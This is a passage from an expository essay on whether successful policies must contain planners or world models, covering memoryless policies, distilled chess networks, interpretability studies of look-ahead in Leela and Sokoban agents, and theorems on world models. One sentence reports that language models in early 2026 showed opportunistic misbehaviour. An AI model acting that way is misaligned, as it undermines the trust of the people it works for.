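A memoryless policy always responds to the same observation in the same way, or with the same probabilities if it is random. It can do very badly when different states look alike. Suppose a deterministic wall-follower does not store which way it is facing. In an east–west corridor, it sees walls to the north and south and must always go the same way, say east. When it reaches the dead end, it steps back west, sees the same two walls and goes east again. It repeats these two steps forever, though 2 bits of memory would be enough to store its direction and avoid the loop.

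Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, showed that there is no limit to how much a memoryless policy can lose in this way, even when it confuses only two states. Their example works like two identical rooms, each with a red and a green button. In room A, pressing red earns 1 point and moves the robot to room B, while pressing green loses 1 point and leaves it where it is. In room B, the colours are the other way round. The possible policies do as follows:

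| Policy | Points per step in the long run |
|---|---|
| Sees which room it is in | +1 |
| Always presses the same button | −1 |
| Presses a random button | 0 |
| Alternates between red and green | +1 |

If each press is worth a million points instead of one, the losses are a million times larger. Pressing a button at random scores much higher than always pressing the same one, but still far below the best score.

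The alternating robot makes at most one mistake and then earns a point on every step. It needs only one bit of memory, to record which button it pressed last. Every memoryless policy fails in this environment, but success doesn't require a planner, or even a way to find out which room the robot is in. Similarly, the robot that had to remember 100 lamps needs 100 bits but never has to compare possible actions. Hidden state can make memory necessary, but any argument that it also makes planning necessary must rely on something else about the task.

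A good memoryless policy can still be hard to design. Littman (1994) proved in *Memoryless Policies* that finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard in general, although search methods found good ones for some small navigation problems. The difficulty falls on whoever builds the policy, who has to choose the same action for all the states that look alike and so can't settle them one at a time.

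## Does a network trained to copy a planner still plan?

A builder who already has a planner can use it to make a policy that doesn't search. Engineers call the technique distillation, and it has four steps:

1. Collect a large number of situations, such as chess positions.
2. Run the planner on each one and record its choice as a label.
3. Feed the situations to a neural network and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the planner's choices become more probable.
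4. Remove the planner. In a new situation, the network produces its answer in a single forward pass, in which the input goes through each layer of the network once.

Training usually penalises the network by −log *P*(*a* | *s*), where *P*(*a* | *s*) is the probability it gives to the action *a* that the planner chose in situation *s*. The penalty is zero when this probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. It depends only on the network's output, so training favours any internal calculation that reproduces the planner's choices, whether or not that calculation resembles the planner's.

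The maze robot with a list also got its moves from a planner, but its list has no entry for situations its builder never recorded. A distilled network gives an answer in every situation, often a good one. Distilled networks are also small enough to build, and nobody deliberately puts a planner in them. These properties make them a more serious problem for the agent-like structure conjecture than giant lookup tables.

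Beren Millidge distinguished direct from amortised optimisers in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). A direct optimiser works out a response to each situation as it arises, and more computing time generally gives it a better one. An amortised optimiser learns a mapping from situations to solutions, using a dataset of solved cases. It is called amortised because the work of collecting the dataset and training on it is spread over many later answers, each of which takes little computation. *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization* reports speed-ups of many orders of magnitude over conventional methods in some applications.

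Millidge points out that a chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing power, while an amortised player has to see millions of games. But this distinction is about how someone obtained the policy. Millidge allows that training could in principle produce a network that searches internally, if searching is the best way to match a planner's answers.

### Grandmaster labels

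Chess is the main test case because planners play it extremely well and it has far too many positions for a lookup table. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) distilled Stockfish 16, an engine that searches through possible continuations. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million games on the chess website Lichess. For each legal move in each position, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken 24 years to compute without parallel processing. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters.

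This network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, where a solution counts only if every move is right. Memorisation can't explain these results, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

The network did less well against other programs. Its rating against bots was 2299, and in a tournament between programs it finished 412 points behind the version of Stockfish that had supplied its labels. On the Elo scale, a player who is *d* points weaker has an expected score of

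> 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

counting a draw as half a win. For 412 points this is about 9%.

The network is given only the current position, so it can't detect when it is about to repeat a position for the third time, which draws the game. It also has trouble finishing games that it is winning easily. Stockfish's labels put every forced win at 100%, so the network isn't trained to prefer a mate in three moves to a mate in five. It also keeps no information from its previous move, and it sometimes switches between winning plans until it draws or even loses. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose the move whenever both the network and Stockfish gave all of the network's top five moves a winning chance above 99%. The system that played on Lichess therefore had a planner to help it finish won games.

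Even without that help, the network may not have been free of planning. The program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It generates candidate actions, predicts something about their results and picks among them, so it is at least close to a planner that looks one move ahead. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) says policies like this can be seen as depth-one search. A network that outputs its move in one pass, without trying the alternatives first, is a cleaner test.

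### What search still adds

The strongest network of that kind comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. Leela normally combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows promising moves to a new position and uses the network to evaluate it. When the search ends, Leela plays the move it visited most often. *Chessformer* (2026) describes distilling games played with this search into a network with 191 million parameters. The new network is rated 2374 when it chooses a move in a single pass, compared with 2299 for the Stockfish copy on the same scale. It reaches 2466 if the program evaluates the position after each legal move, which is again a one-move search.

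Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tried to improve the single-pass version by having it play against itself without search. At best it gained about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8. They also trained a copy on puzzles alone. The share of a large test set it solved rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points. Skill at solving puzzles is therefore a poor measure of how well a network plays in general.

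Search still makes a large difference to the same network:

| Network | Rating without search | Rating with search | Expected score without search against with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 (400 simulations per move) | 1.8% |
| An earlier Leela network | 2292 | 2858 (400 simulations per move) | 3.7% |
| A network trained on limited hardware | 1658 | 3251 (100,000 searches per move) | 0.01% |

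The first two rows are from Ruoss and colleagues. The third is from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) and uses a different rating scale, so only the differences within each row are comparable. In the third row, the last tenfold increase in search added 137 points, so most of the benefit comes from the earlier increases.

These gaps show that distillation loses something, but the networks may still plan. Adding a longer search would also improve a planner that can look only a short way ahead. Researchers have to look inside the networks to find out what they do.

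### Future moves inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network is a distilled policy, because its developers trained it on records of an earlier model's searches. It has a separate set of activations (the numbers it calculates as it runs) for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to see where it stores information.

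They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. They count each player's turn as one move, so the first and third moves in a sequence of three belong to the same player. If the network looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

In one experiment, researchers made a small change to the position, such as adding a piece, that altered the network's preferred move. They ran the network on both positions and copied the activations for a single square and layer from the altered run into the original one. Copying the activations for the third move's destination square at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 other squares, which exclude the altered square and the first move's destination, gave an average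 reduction of only 0.55.

They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. When they set to zero the one number that controls this link, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that predicts a particular fact from a network's activations. It predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy. A probe can sometimes learn to work out the answer itself, so they trained the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. That probe's accuracy was 15%.

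This is strong evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them, at least in difficult puzzles chosen to require looking ahead. But Jenner and colleagues looked only at the best line of play and didn't test whether the network compares different lines, which a planner has to do. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network represents more than one line and has information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though the extent varied greatly between positions. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that the calculations behind rival candidate moves in a newer Leela network run largely in parallel.

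In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, White can give checkmate immediately, but the network gives the mating move a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%. They attribute the mistake to features that give too much weight to defending White's own position. An ordinary search would have found the mate by trying each legal move and checking the result.

### A correct answer that the network doesn't play

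In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found that such mistakes are common. They worked out which move the network studied by Jenner and colleagues would play without its later layers. On many puzzles, it had the right move at an intermediate layer but a wrong one at the end. They repeated the earlier experiments on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and still found the signs of look-ahead, though the effects were somewhat weaker.

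The correct move was usually a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers were biased towards safe play. When they adjusted the activations to counteract this, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

A second output of the network estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate is higher after the correct move than after the move the network prefers. A planner that used these estimates to look one move ahead would therefore avoid nearly all of these mistakes.

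The late layers also help the network, whose rating falls from 2268 to 1670 without the last one. A preference for safe moves presumably helps in most games and hurts in positions where a sacrifice wins. This tradeoff may also explain why the copy trained on puzzles became a weaker player.

A planner chooses an action because of its predicted results. In the forgotten puzzles, the network seems to calculate the results but then choose on other grounds. It has some of the parts of a planner, but they don't always decide the move.

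### Planning in Sokoban

The clearest evidence of a planner inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a push that looks harmless at the time can make the puzzle impossible to solve. This makes Sokoban different from the mazes where simple rules do well.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned to play by trial and error. It had no planner to copy, so it is not a distilled policy. It is also recurrent, meaning that it keeps activations from one step to the next, and it runs its three layers three times before each action.

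They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next enter it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each probe had 160 parameters and took as input the activations for only one square, yet it did much better than a similar probe given the puzzle itself. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the network starts to form a short route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one.

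To test whether these routes affect what the network does, they designed 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player and 200 with a short and a long path for a box. They changed the network's activations to represent the long path and counted how often it took that path and still solved the level. As a control, they made changes of similar size in random directions.

| Layer changed | Player's path | Random control | Box's path | Random control |
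|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls for the player's path have standard deviations of over 30 percentage points across runs, so those comparisons are less precise than they look. The third-layer result for boxes is more convincing.

Bush and colleagues also made the network wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers. The routes that the probes read from it became more accurate during the wait. The extra time started to help the network solve more levels at about the point in training when the probes began to find good routes. An ordinary reactive rule would gain nothing from waiting, because the puzzle doesn't change.

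In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a network of the same general type. Certain activations, which they call path channels, store future moves. The weights between these channels encode how each action changes a position on the grid, which amounts to part of a world model. These weights extend a route forwards from a box and backwards from a target. When a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can develop.

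So training can produce a planner that nobody designed. This supports the conjecture's general idea, although one type of network in one game can't show that good performance requires a planner.

### How much can one pass calculate?

The Sokoban network can run its layers again if it needs more time, but Leela's network has to output a move after 15 layers, however difficult the position is. If each step of a task needs the result of the one before, and a layer can do at most *c* steps, then a network with *L* layers can do at most *cL* steps. A planner that runs in a loop is limited only by time.

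A 15-layer network may still be able to look more than 15 moves ahead, because some tasks that seem to need many steps have shortcuts. Suppose every square on the board has an arrow pointing to another square, and the task is to follow 16 arrows from a given start. A network could follow one arrow per layer, using 16 layers, but it could also do the task in four. The first layer would work out, for every square at once, where two arrows lead. The second would combine pairs of these double jumps to find where four arrows lead, the third would find where eight lead, and the fourth where 16 lead.

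Looking ahead in chess is harder to shorten in this way, because the moves available later depend on what both players did earlier, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly. A mate in five takes nine turns, counting both players, and with 30 legal moves per turn there are about 2 × 10¹³ sequences. The newest Leela network does about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per pass. Even at one operation per sequence, it could examine less than a thousandth of them. Chess engines that search also skip most sequences, but they can spend longer on a position that turns out to be difficult.

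A single-pass network should therefore do worse as combinations get longer. Miłosz and colleagues measured this for the newest Leela network on forced mates of different lengths:

| Mate in | Whole solution correct | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

Longer mates give the network more chances to go wrong, which would lower the middle column even if every move were equally easy. The last column roughly corrects for this. After the correct first move of a mate in five, a mate in four remains, which the network solves 77.2% of the time. Dividing the 58.0% solve rate for mates in five by 77.2% gives about 75% for the first move alone. This assumes that the remaining mates are about as hard as the ones in the test set. If so, the network has more trouble even starting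 a long combination than starting a short one.

The decline fits a limit on sequential steps but doesn't prove one, since long mates are probably also rarer in the training games. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in small networks with the number of parameters fixed. Accuracy on puzzles was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32, so something other than a lack of layers must have limited the 32-layer network.

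Another way around the limit is to train a network to refine its predictions of future play over several passes. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* reports that such a network beat one using Monte Carlo tree search by 542 rating points. The comparison makes the method look better than it is, because in one of the two settings tested, adding tree search to the ordinary network had raised its rating by only 2 points.

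### Are language models lookup tables of circuits?

A language model learns to predict text written by people, who often planned what they wrote. Its training is therefore a loose form of distillation, even though nobody uses a planner to label the text. At run time, the model produces one token (a word or part of a word) per forward pass, adds it to the text and runs again.

According to one account, such a model is something like a lookup table whose entries are short calculations, or circuits, instead of answers. Each forward pass selects a few circuits from an enormous stock. There can be more circuits than neurons, because different circuits use the same neurons in different combinations. The circuits are shallow because the number of layers is fixed, but the output of one can be the input of another. Such a system could be very capable without containing a planner. The account rests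 partly on how models behaved in early 2026. They tended to try one strategy after another without learning much from the details of each failure, and their misbehaviour looked opportunistic rather than part of a longer plan.

One objection is that shallow parts can combine into a deep computation. A logic gate is about as shallow as a circuit can be, yet any program can run on logic gates. Similarly, a model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering makes 1,000 passes through its network, and each pass can build on the text so far.

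A transformer can carry more from one pass to the next than the dozen or so bits in a token, because it can also read its own activations from earlier positions in the text. But a layer can only use activations from the layers below it, so a chain of steps that relies on activations alone has to end at the top layer. The model can continue the chain only by writing a token, which sends a result back to the bottom layer.

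Interpretability research has found some planning within this process. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that when one of its Claude models writes a rhyming poem, it picks the word that will end a line before writing the line, then writes towards it. They also found that to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activates a representation of Texas and then uses it to get to Austin. The Texas result fits the account of shallow circuits, since it is one lookup followed by another. The rhyming result is harder to fit, because a future word guides the choice of the words before it. Even so, the model looks only one line ahead, and choosing a rhyme is very different from comparing the consequences of different actions.

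*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) claims that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. Its example of a rare task is "chmess", a version of chess with slightly different rules. The theory needs an independent measure of similarity, because otherwise any success can count as proof that the training data contained something similar. It is also a theory of performance and has little bearing on structure. A dedicated chess engine contains a planner, but it would fail at chmess until somebody changed its code.

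A language model that has no planner within a single pass could still be part of a system that has one. When a model writes down several options, predicts what each would lead to and acts on the best, the whole system contains a planner by the definition used so far, provided that the written comparison determines the action. Part of the planning is then in the text. Millidge similarly describes step-by-step reasoning as a very basic form of direct optimisation.

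### Which distilled policies are counterexamples?

A network can copy a planner in one small maze without predicting anything, so it can refute the naive version of the conjecture, as the 200-bit grid table does.

Strong chess networks are much weaker counterexamples than they seemed in 2024. The Leela network represents future moves, and these representations affect its choice. Some evidence suggests that it also handles several candidate moves at once. But it looks ahead much more in some positions than in others, and its later layers often override the result. It is probably best described as a partial planner combined with many learned preferences. The network trained to copy Stockfish may well be similar, but the experiments on Leela can't establish that.

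The recurrent Sokoban networks seem to contain planners, but they learned to plan without copying one. They therefore don't show that a network trained to copy a planner learns to plan itself.

Comparing behaviour is not enough to settle such cases. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, compares policies that copy actions directly with policies that first predict a future and then infer an action to go with it. With no limit on size, both types can produce the same behaviour, and if both learn perfectly from the same demonstrations, they end up with the same policy. Predicting the future is therefore not enough to make a controller a planner. Yu's criterion is whether the controller predicts what would happen under each of several specified actions and compares the results.

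That suggests a test. Take a position in which the policy prefers move A to a reasonable alternative, B:

1. Use probes to find the activations that represent what B would lead to, and check them against the same probes on a network with random weights.
2. Change those activations so that B appears to lead to a win, leaving the board and the representation of B itself alone.
3. See whether the policy switches to B.
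4. Repeat with changes of the same size in random directions, and in positions unlike the training data.

A planner should switch after the targeted change, while the random ones should rarely affect its choice. If a policy plays A out of habit, either it will have no activations representing the alternative's predicted result, or changing them will make no difference. Existing experiments come close to this test. Jenner and colleagues interfered with the consequences of the best move, and Bush and colleagues changed the plan itself, but neither changed the predicted result of a rejected alternative to see whether the network would then choose it.

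A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a network might represent consequences in a form that simple probes can't detect. Giving the policy more time is a useful second check where the design allows it, as in Sokoban. Changing the rules is less useful, because a network that fails at chmess may have no planner, or may have one with the ordinary rules of chess built into its weights.

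## Which tasks are too narrow to require a world model?

A robot that always starts in a straight corridor with the exit at the east end can succeed every time by walking east, without storing anything about corridors. How much a successful policy has to encode about its environment therefore depends on the tasks.

### The good regulator theorem

People often quote a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, as proof that every controller must model what it controls. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims in its abstract that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with whatever it regulates, which would mean that the two correspond exactly, state for state. It concludes that making a model is necessary.

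The theorem itself is much weaker. It proves only that, among the most successful regulators, the simplest choose their action as a function of the system's state. The system is in some state, the regulator responds with an action, and together these determine an outcome. The regulator is most successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by their entropy. If it sometimes took different actions in the same state, and these led to different outcomes, it could reduce the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall. The best regulators therefore produce only one outcome in each state, and the simplest of them take only one action in each state.

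*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that this function can be constant. Suppose the task is to keep the light in a photographer's darkroom at the same level whether the weather outside is sunny, cloudy or stormy. A shutter that stays closed does this perfectly. The light level never varies, so the entropy of the outcome is zero. The action is also a function of the weather, because it is "closed" in all three cases. If being such a function were enough to make something a model, a closed shutter would be a model of the weather.

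In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth calls the title and summary of the original theorem paper perhaps "the most misleading" of any maths paper he has seen, and tries to repair the result. Another forum post, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, calls the main theorem correct but trivial.

Richens and colleagues set a higher standard for a world model. Their environments have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities of moving from each state to each other state after each action. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities with limited error. Someone who sees only a policy's choices can work out the probabilities if the policy succeeds at a wide enough range of long goals, but for several narrower sets of tasks, the choices provably do not determine them.

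### Goals for the very next step

A goal-conditioned policy receives a goal as part of its input. Suppose that every goal has the form "be in one of these states after your next action", and that the policy is optimal for all of them. Theorem 2 of Richens and colleagues states that this policy's choices put no useful limit on any single transition probability. The proof runs as follows:

1. For each starting state and each set of target states, the policy only has to pick the action most likely to lead into the set. An answer table with one action for each combination describes everything it does.
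2. Consider an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every action is then equally good for every goal, so every possible answer table is optimal.
3. In an environment like this, the probability of moving from one given state to another can have any value. The answer table is optimal whatever the value is, so it can't reveal it.

A lamp that is either on or off is enough to check this. The lamp is off, and the agent can press a switch or wait. The first row of this table gives the true probabilities, and the other rows give alternatives.

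| Chance of "on" after pressing | Chance of "on" after waiting | Best action if the goal is "on" | Best action if the goal is "off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | Press | Wait |
| 0.5007 | 0.5 | Press | Wait |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | Press | Wait |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Either | Either |

A policy that presses for "on" and waits for "off" is optimal in every row, so its choices don't show whether pressing works 90% of the time or 3%. (Pressing can't have a probability of exactly 0 here, because Richens and colleagues assume that every state is reachable from every other, but it can be as close to 0 as you like.)

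The last row corresponds to the environment in the proof, where actions have no effect, which leaves the agent nothing to learn. The theorem doesn't depend on this special case. In the second row, the difference between the two actions is a thousandth of its true size, and the best action for each goal is still the same.

The policy shows that pressing is at least as likely as waiting to turn the lamp on, which rules out half of all possible pairs of probabilities. Richens and colleagues write that no procedure can "even partially determine" the transition probabilities from such a policy, which is true of each probability alone but not of comparisons between them.

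A limit on a policy's size might require more structure than good performance alone does. With 20 states there are 2²⁰ possible sets of target states, so the answer table needs about 21 million entries, one for each combination of current state and target set. A full list of transition probabilities for 20 states and five actions has only 2,000. A policy too small to hold the answer table would need a more compact way to rank the actions, such as storing the transition probabilities. The stored probabilities wouldn't have to be correct, though, because any numbers that put the actions in the right order would do.

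### A single reward

Many policies only ever pursue one goal, which is to collect as much of a fixed reward as possible. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, work out how much an optimal policy of this kind reveals. They consider environments with *n* states and *m* actions, and a reward that depends on the state and isn't the same in all of them. The policy sees the state, has no memory and always takes the same action in the same state. An observer starts out treating all possible transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal. On average, the observer gains exactly

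> *n* log₂ *m* bits

of information about the environment. The argument has three parts:

- There are *mⁿ* possible policies, since each of the *n* states can have any of *m* actions.
- Almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy, because exact ties are infinitely rare.
- Each policy is optimal in an equal share of the environments. Swapping the effects of two actions in some of the states turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best, and the swap doesn't change how much of the space of environments is involved.

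Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments down to one of *mⁿ* equal parts, which provides log₂(*mⁿ*) = *n* log₂ *m* bits of information. In the lamp example, this is 2 bits. If the reward is for having the lamp on, the optimal policy shows whether pressing or waiting is more likely to leave the lamp on in each of the two states.

For 20 states and five actions, the formula gives 20 × 2.32, or about 46.4 bits. A table with one row per state also takes 46.4 bits, because each row has to identify one of five actions. The two figures have to be this close, since a policy can't convey more information than it takes to write down, and here it conveys the maximum. (For 100 states and four actions the formula gives 200 bits, the size of the earlier table for the 100-cell grid.)

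The environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent transition probabilities. Learning just one bit about each would take 1,900 bits, about 41 times as much information as the policy contains.

Harwood and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that an optimal policy needs. That name seems generous, because the 46.4 bits identify the best action in each state for one reward, but not what any action leads to. If the reward moved to a different state, those bits would generally not be enough to find the new best actions.

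The result also depends on what the observer knows beforehand. It holds whenever the observer's initial beliefs treat the actions as interchangeable, so that no action is more likely than another to be the right one. This condition fails for the robot in the corridors. An observer who already knows that the exit is always at the east end gains 0 bits from learning that walking east is optimal.

### Yes-or-no bets

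A policy that can answer any number of questions about the future may still reveal little if the questions are too coarse. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) considers agents that don't see the whole state and have to bet on what they will observe. Each bet specifies a series of actions and a set of possible observation sequences, and the agent bets on whether its observations will fall in that set. The best strategy is to bet "yes" if the probability that they will is above one half and "no" if it is below.

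Proposition 1 of the paper states that the optimal answers to every bet of this kind don't always determine the probabilities. Nayebi proves it with a four-state environment, which we can picture as a box with a coloured light inside. The light is red with probability *r* > 1/2 and otherwise green. At first the agent sees only a closed box. The box opens whatever the agent does next, and the agent then sees the same colour at every step.

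A "yes" bet on a set of observation sequences wins with probability 1 if the set includes both "red every time" and "green every time", *r* if it includes only the first of these, 1 − *r* if it includes only the second, and 0 if it includes neither. Since *r* is more than one half, the agent should bet "yes" exactly when the set includes "red every time". The agent therefore makes the same choices whether *r* is 0.6 or 0.9, although it wins more of its bets on red when *r* is 0.9.

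The agent's actions have no effect in this environment, which makes it a very simple case, but one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. We could infer more from the agent's choices if it also had to compare each bet with lotteries of known odds.

If the set of bets is unbalanced, even a constant policy can have low average regret. Suppose that 98 out of 100 bets are on events with a probability of 0.9, and the other two are on events with a probability of 0.1. Always betting "yes" is optimal for the 98. For the other two, it wins with probability 0.1, while "no" would win with probability 0.9, so the regret is 1 − 0.1/0.9, or 89%. The average regret over all 100 bets is only 1.8%. Nayebi identifies this as the flaw in the good regulator theorem, and avoids it by assuming that "yes" is clearly the best answer for a reasonable share of the bets and "no" is clearly the best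 for another reasonable share.

### When all states look alike

Whether a task requires knowledge of the environment can depend on how the goal is worded. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) discusses an extreme case in which every state produces the same observation. An example would be a robot in a dark maze with a slippery floor, whose sensor always gives the same reading.

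If the robot's goals concern only its own actions and sensor readings, the robot can be optimal without knowing anything about the maze, because the next reading will be the same as the last one wherever the robot is.

Cifuentes proves that if the goals concern the robot's real position, an optimal policy's choices still reveal the transition probabilities, even though the robot can't see where it is. The goals in the proof make the robot commit to a prediction with its first action. For example, one action might commit it to the prediction that at most six of its next ten attempts to move north from a certain square will succeed, and another to the prediction that more than six will. The robot uses its knowledge of the maze only in that first choice. After that it can wander at random, because it will eventually make ten attempts from that square, without ever knowing that it was there.

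Cifuentes notes that an agent can therefore achieve a goal without realising it. Wandering at random is optimal only because the goals have no deadline, and Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for taking longer might make the theorem false.

### Competence at only some goals

Real systems usually do well at some goals and badly at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that we should expect this, because nearly all policies fail to meet any guarantee that covers every goal. They prove that for any suboptimal deterministic policy without memory, there are goals, possibly very long ones, on which its failure rate relative to the best policy is arbitrarily close to 100%. Small flaws can add up this way when a goal repeats the same sub-goal many times. If a policy succeeds at each repetition 99% as often as the best policy, and the repetitions are independent,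 then it completes 300 repetitions in a row only about 5% as often.

Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. They use goals whose best possible chance of success depends on a single transition probability. They call the transition certified if the policy does well on these goals, because its choices then closely determine that probability. The procedure needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, as a reference, so it is a way to audit an agent in an environment the tester already understands.

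Outside the certified transitions, the policy's choices can be misleading. If a policy performs badly on some set of goals, Lu and colleagues prove that there is a false environment in which the same policy would count as competent. An observer who wrongly assumed that the policy was competent could then infer the false environment. At least one transition probability in it differs from the true one by more than

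> (*γ* − *δ*) *P* / ((2 − *δ*) *n*),

where *n* is the goal depth, *P* is the best possible chance of success, *γ* is the policy's shortfall in the true environment and *δ* is the shortfall that the observer allows for. If *γ* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.1, *P* = 1 and *n* = 10, this is only about 0.02, and it shrinks as the goals get longer. So the theorem guarantees that some false environment fits, but the guaranteed error is small.

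Their demonstration uses a maze with 625 states and an agent that plans shortest routes on an imperfect learned model. They first placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent consistently took near-optimal routes to fetch the key and open the door. When they placed a pen and some paper where certification had failed, the agent moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. This agent has a world model and a planner because its designers gave it both, but someone who had only watched it open doors could not have known how bad the model was elsewhere.

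### How to tell that a task set is too narrow

Most of these limits rest on two environments that differ but share a successful policy. If a policy scores well enough in both, no theorem based on its performance can establish which one it is in. The only distinctions a set of tasks forces a policy to reflect are those the tasks test. Nayebi makes the same point about such theorems.

A simple check for any proposed task set is to change the environment and see whether the old policy is still good enough. For example, in a 100-cell grid with no internal walls, the robot can cross any of 180 boundaries between neighbouring cells. The 200-bit table sends it across only 99 of them, one for each cell other than the exit. Adding walls on any of the other 81 boundaries would not block a route in the table or create a shortcut, so the table would still be optimal. It is therefore optimal for 2⁸¹ mazes,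 or about 2.4 × 10²⁴. A world model would have to distinguish between all of them, because any two differ in the result of at least one move.

The same reasoning covers the wall-following robot, which needs no changes when someone rearranges a loop-free maze into another one.

A policy may contain a world model even if its tasks are too narrow to require one. The agent in the 625-state maze, for example, would encode more than it needed if it only ever had to fetch one key. But we can't infer from good performance on such narrow tasks that a policy contains a world model.

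### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In the best-known observed case, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to produce taxi routes turn by turn. They used pickup and drop-off points from New York City's records and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They made three sets of training routes: shortest paths, noisy shortest paths, and random walks. The transformers used the GPT-2 architecture, with 89.3 million parameters for the shortest paths and 1.5 billion for the other two sets.

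The networks navigated well on ordinary rides, but the street maps that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from each network's routes bore little resemblance to Manhattan. The networks' route planning also broke down when the researchers forced them to take detours.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) improved on these results with a new training objective and a deeper network, which had 48 layers instead of 12 but about the same number of parameters (88 million). Adding layers helped substantially, but making them wider made almost no difference. This makes sense if the difficulty is keeping track of position, since a network has to combine every turn so far to work out where it is.

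*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) kept 12 layers but trained the network to predict several turns at once. This also made it more robust to detours, although the test was mild, with a 1% chance of a forced detour at each turn. About 61% of 50-turn rides would have had no detours.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a harsher test. At each step, the network had a 75% chance of being forced to take the legal move to which it assigned the lowest probability, as long as the goal remained within reach. Of 10,000 rides, 63.6% still ended at the goal, while 25.6% included an illegal move and 10.7% stopped in the wrong place.

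*World Modeling in Transformers* also offers an explanation for the failures. A single forced move does little immediate damage to the network's internal record of its position. But repeated detours produce long, unlikely rides far from their goals, and the network updates its record less reliably on these rides. Editing the record helped the network recover.

This gives another possible explanation for the incoherent maps of 2024. A driver with a perfect map who is wrong about which street the car is on will also attempt impossible turns, and a map reconstructed from those turns will be nonsense. The taxi networks may therefore have represented Manhattan's streets more accurately than their routes implied, which makes them a weaker example of success without a world model than they first seemed. The taxi task is still a good example of one that tests too little, because a network can do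 well on ordinary rides without being able to track its location on an unusual one.

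## Which tasks do require a world model, and can a lookup table still pass?

A tester can infer a transition probability from a policy's choices if the best choice depends on that probability and the tester can adjust the task until the choice changes. Richens and colleagues designed goals that work this way, and their Theorem 1 bounds the error in the probabilities recovered from a good enough policy.

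### Finding where the choice flips

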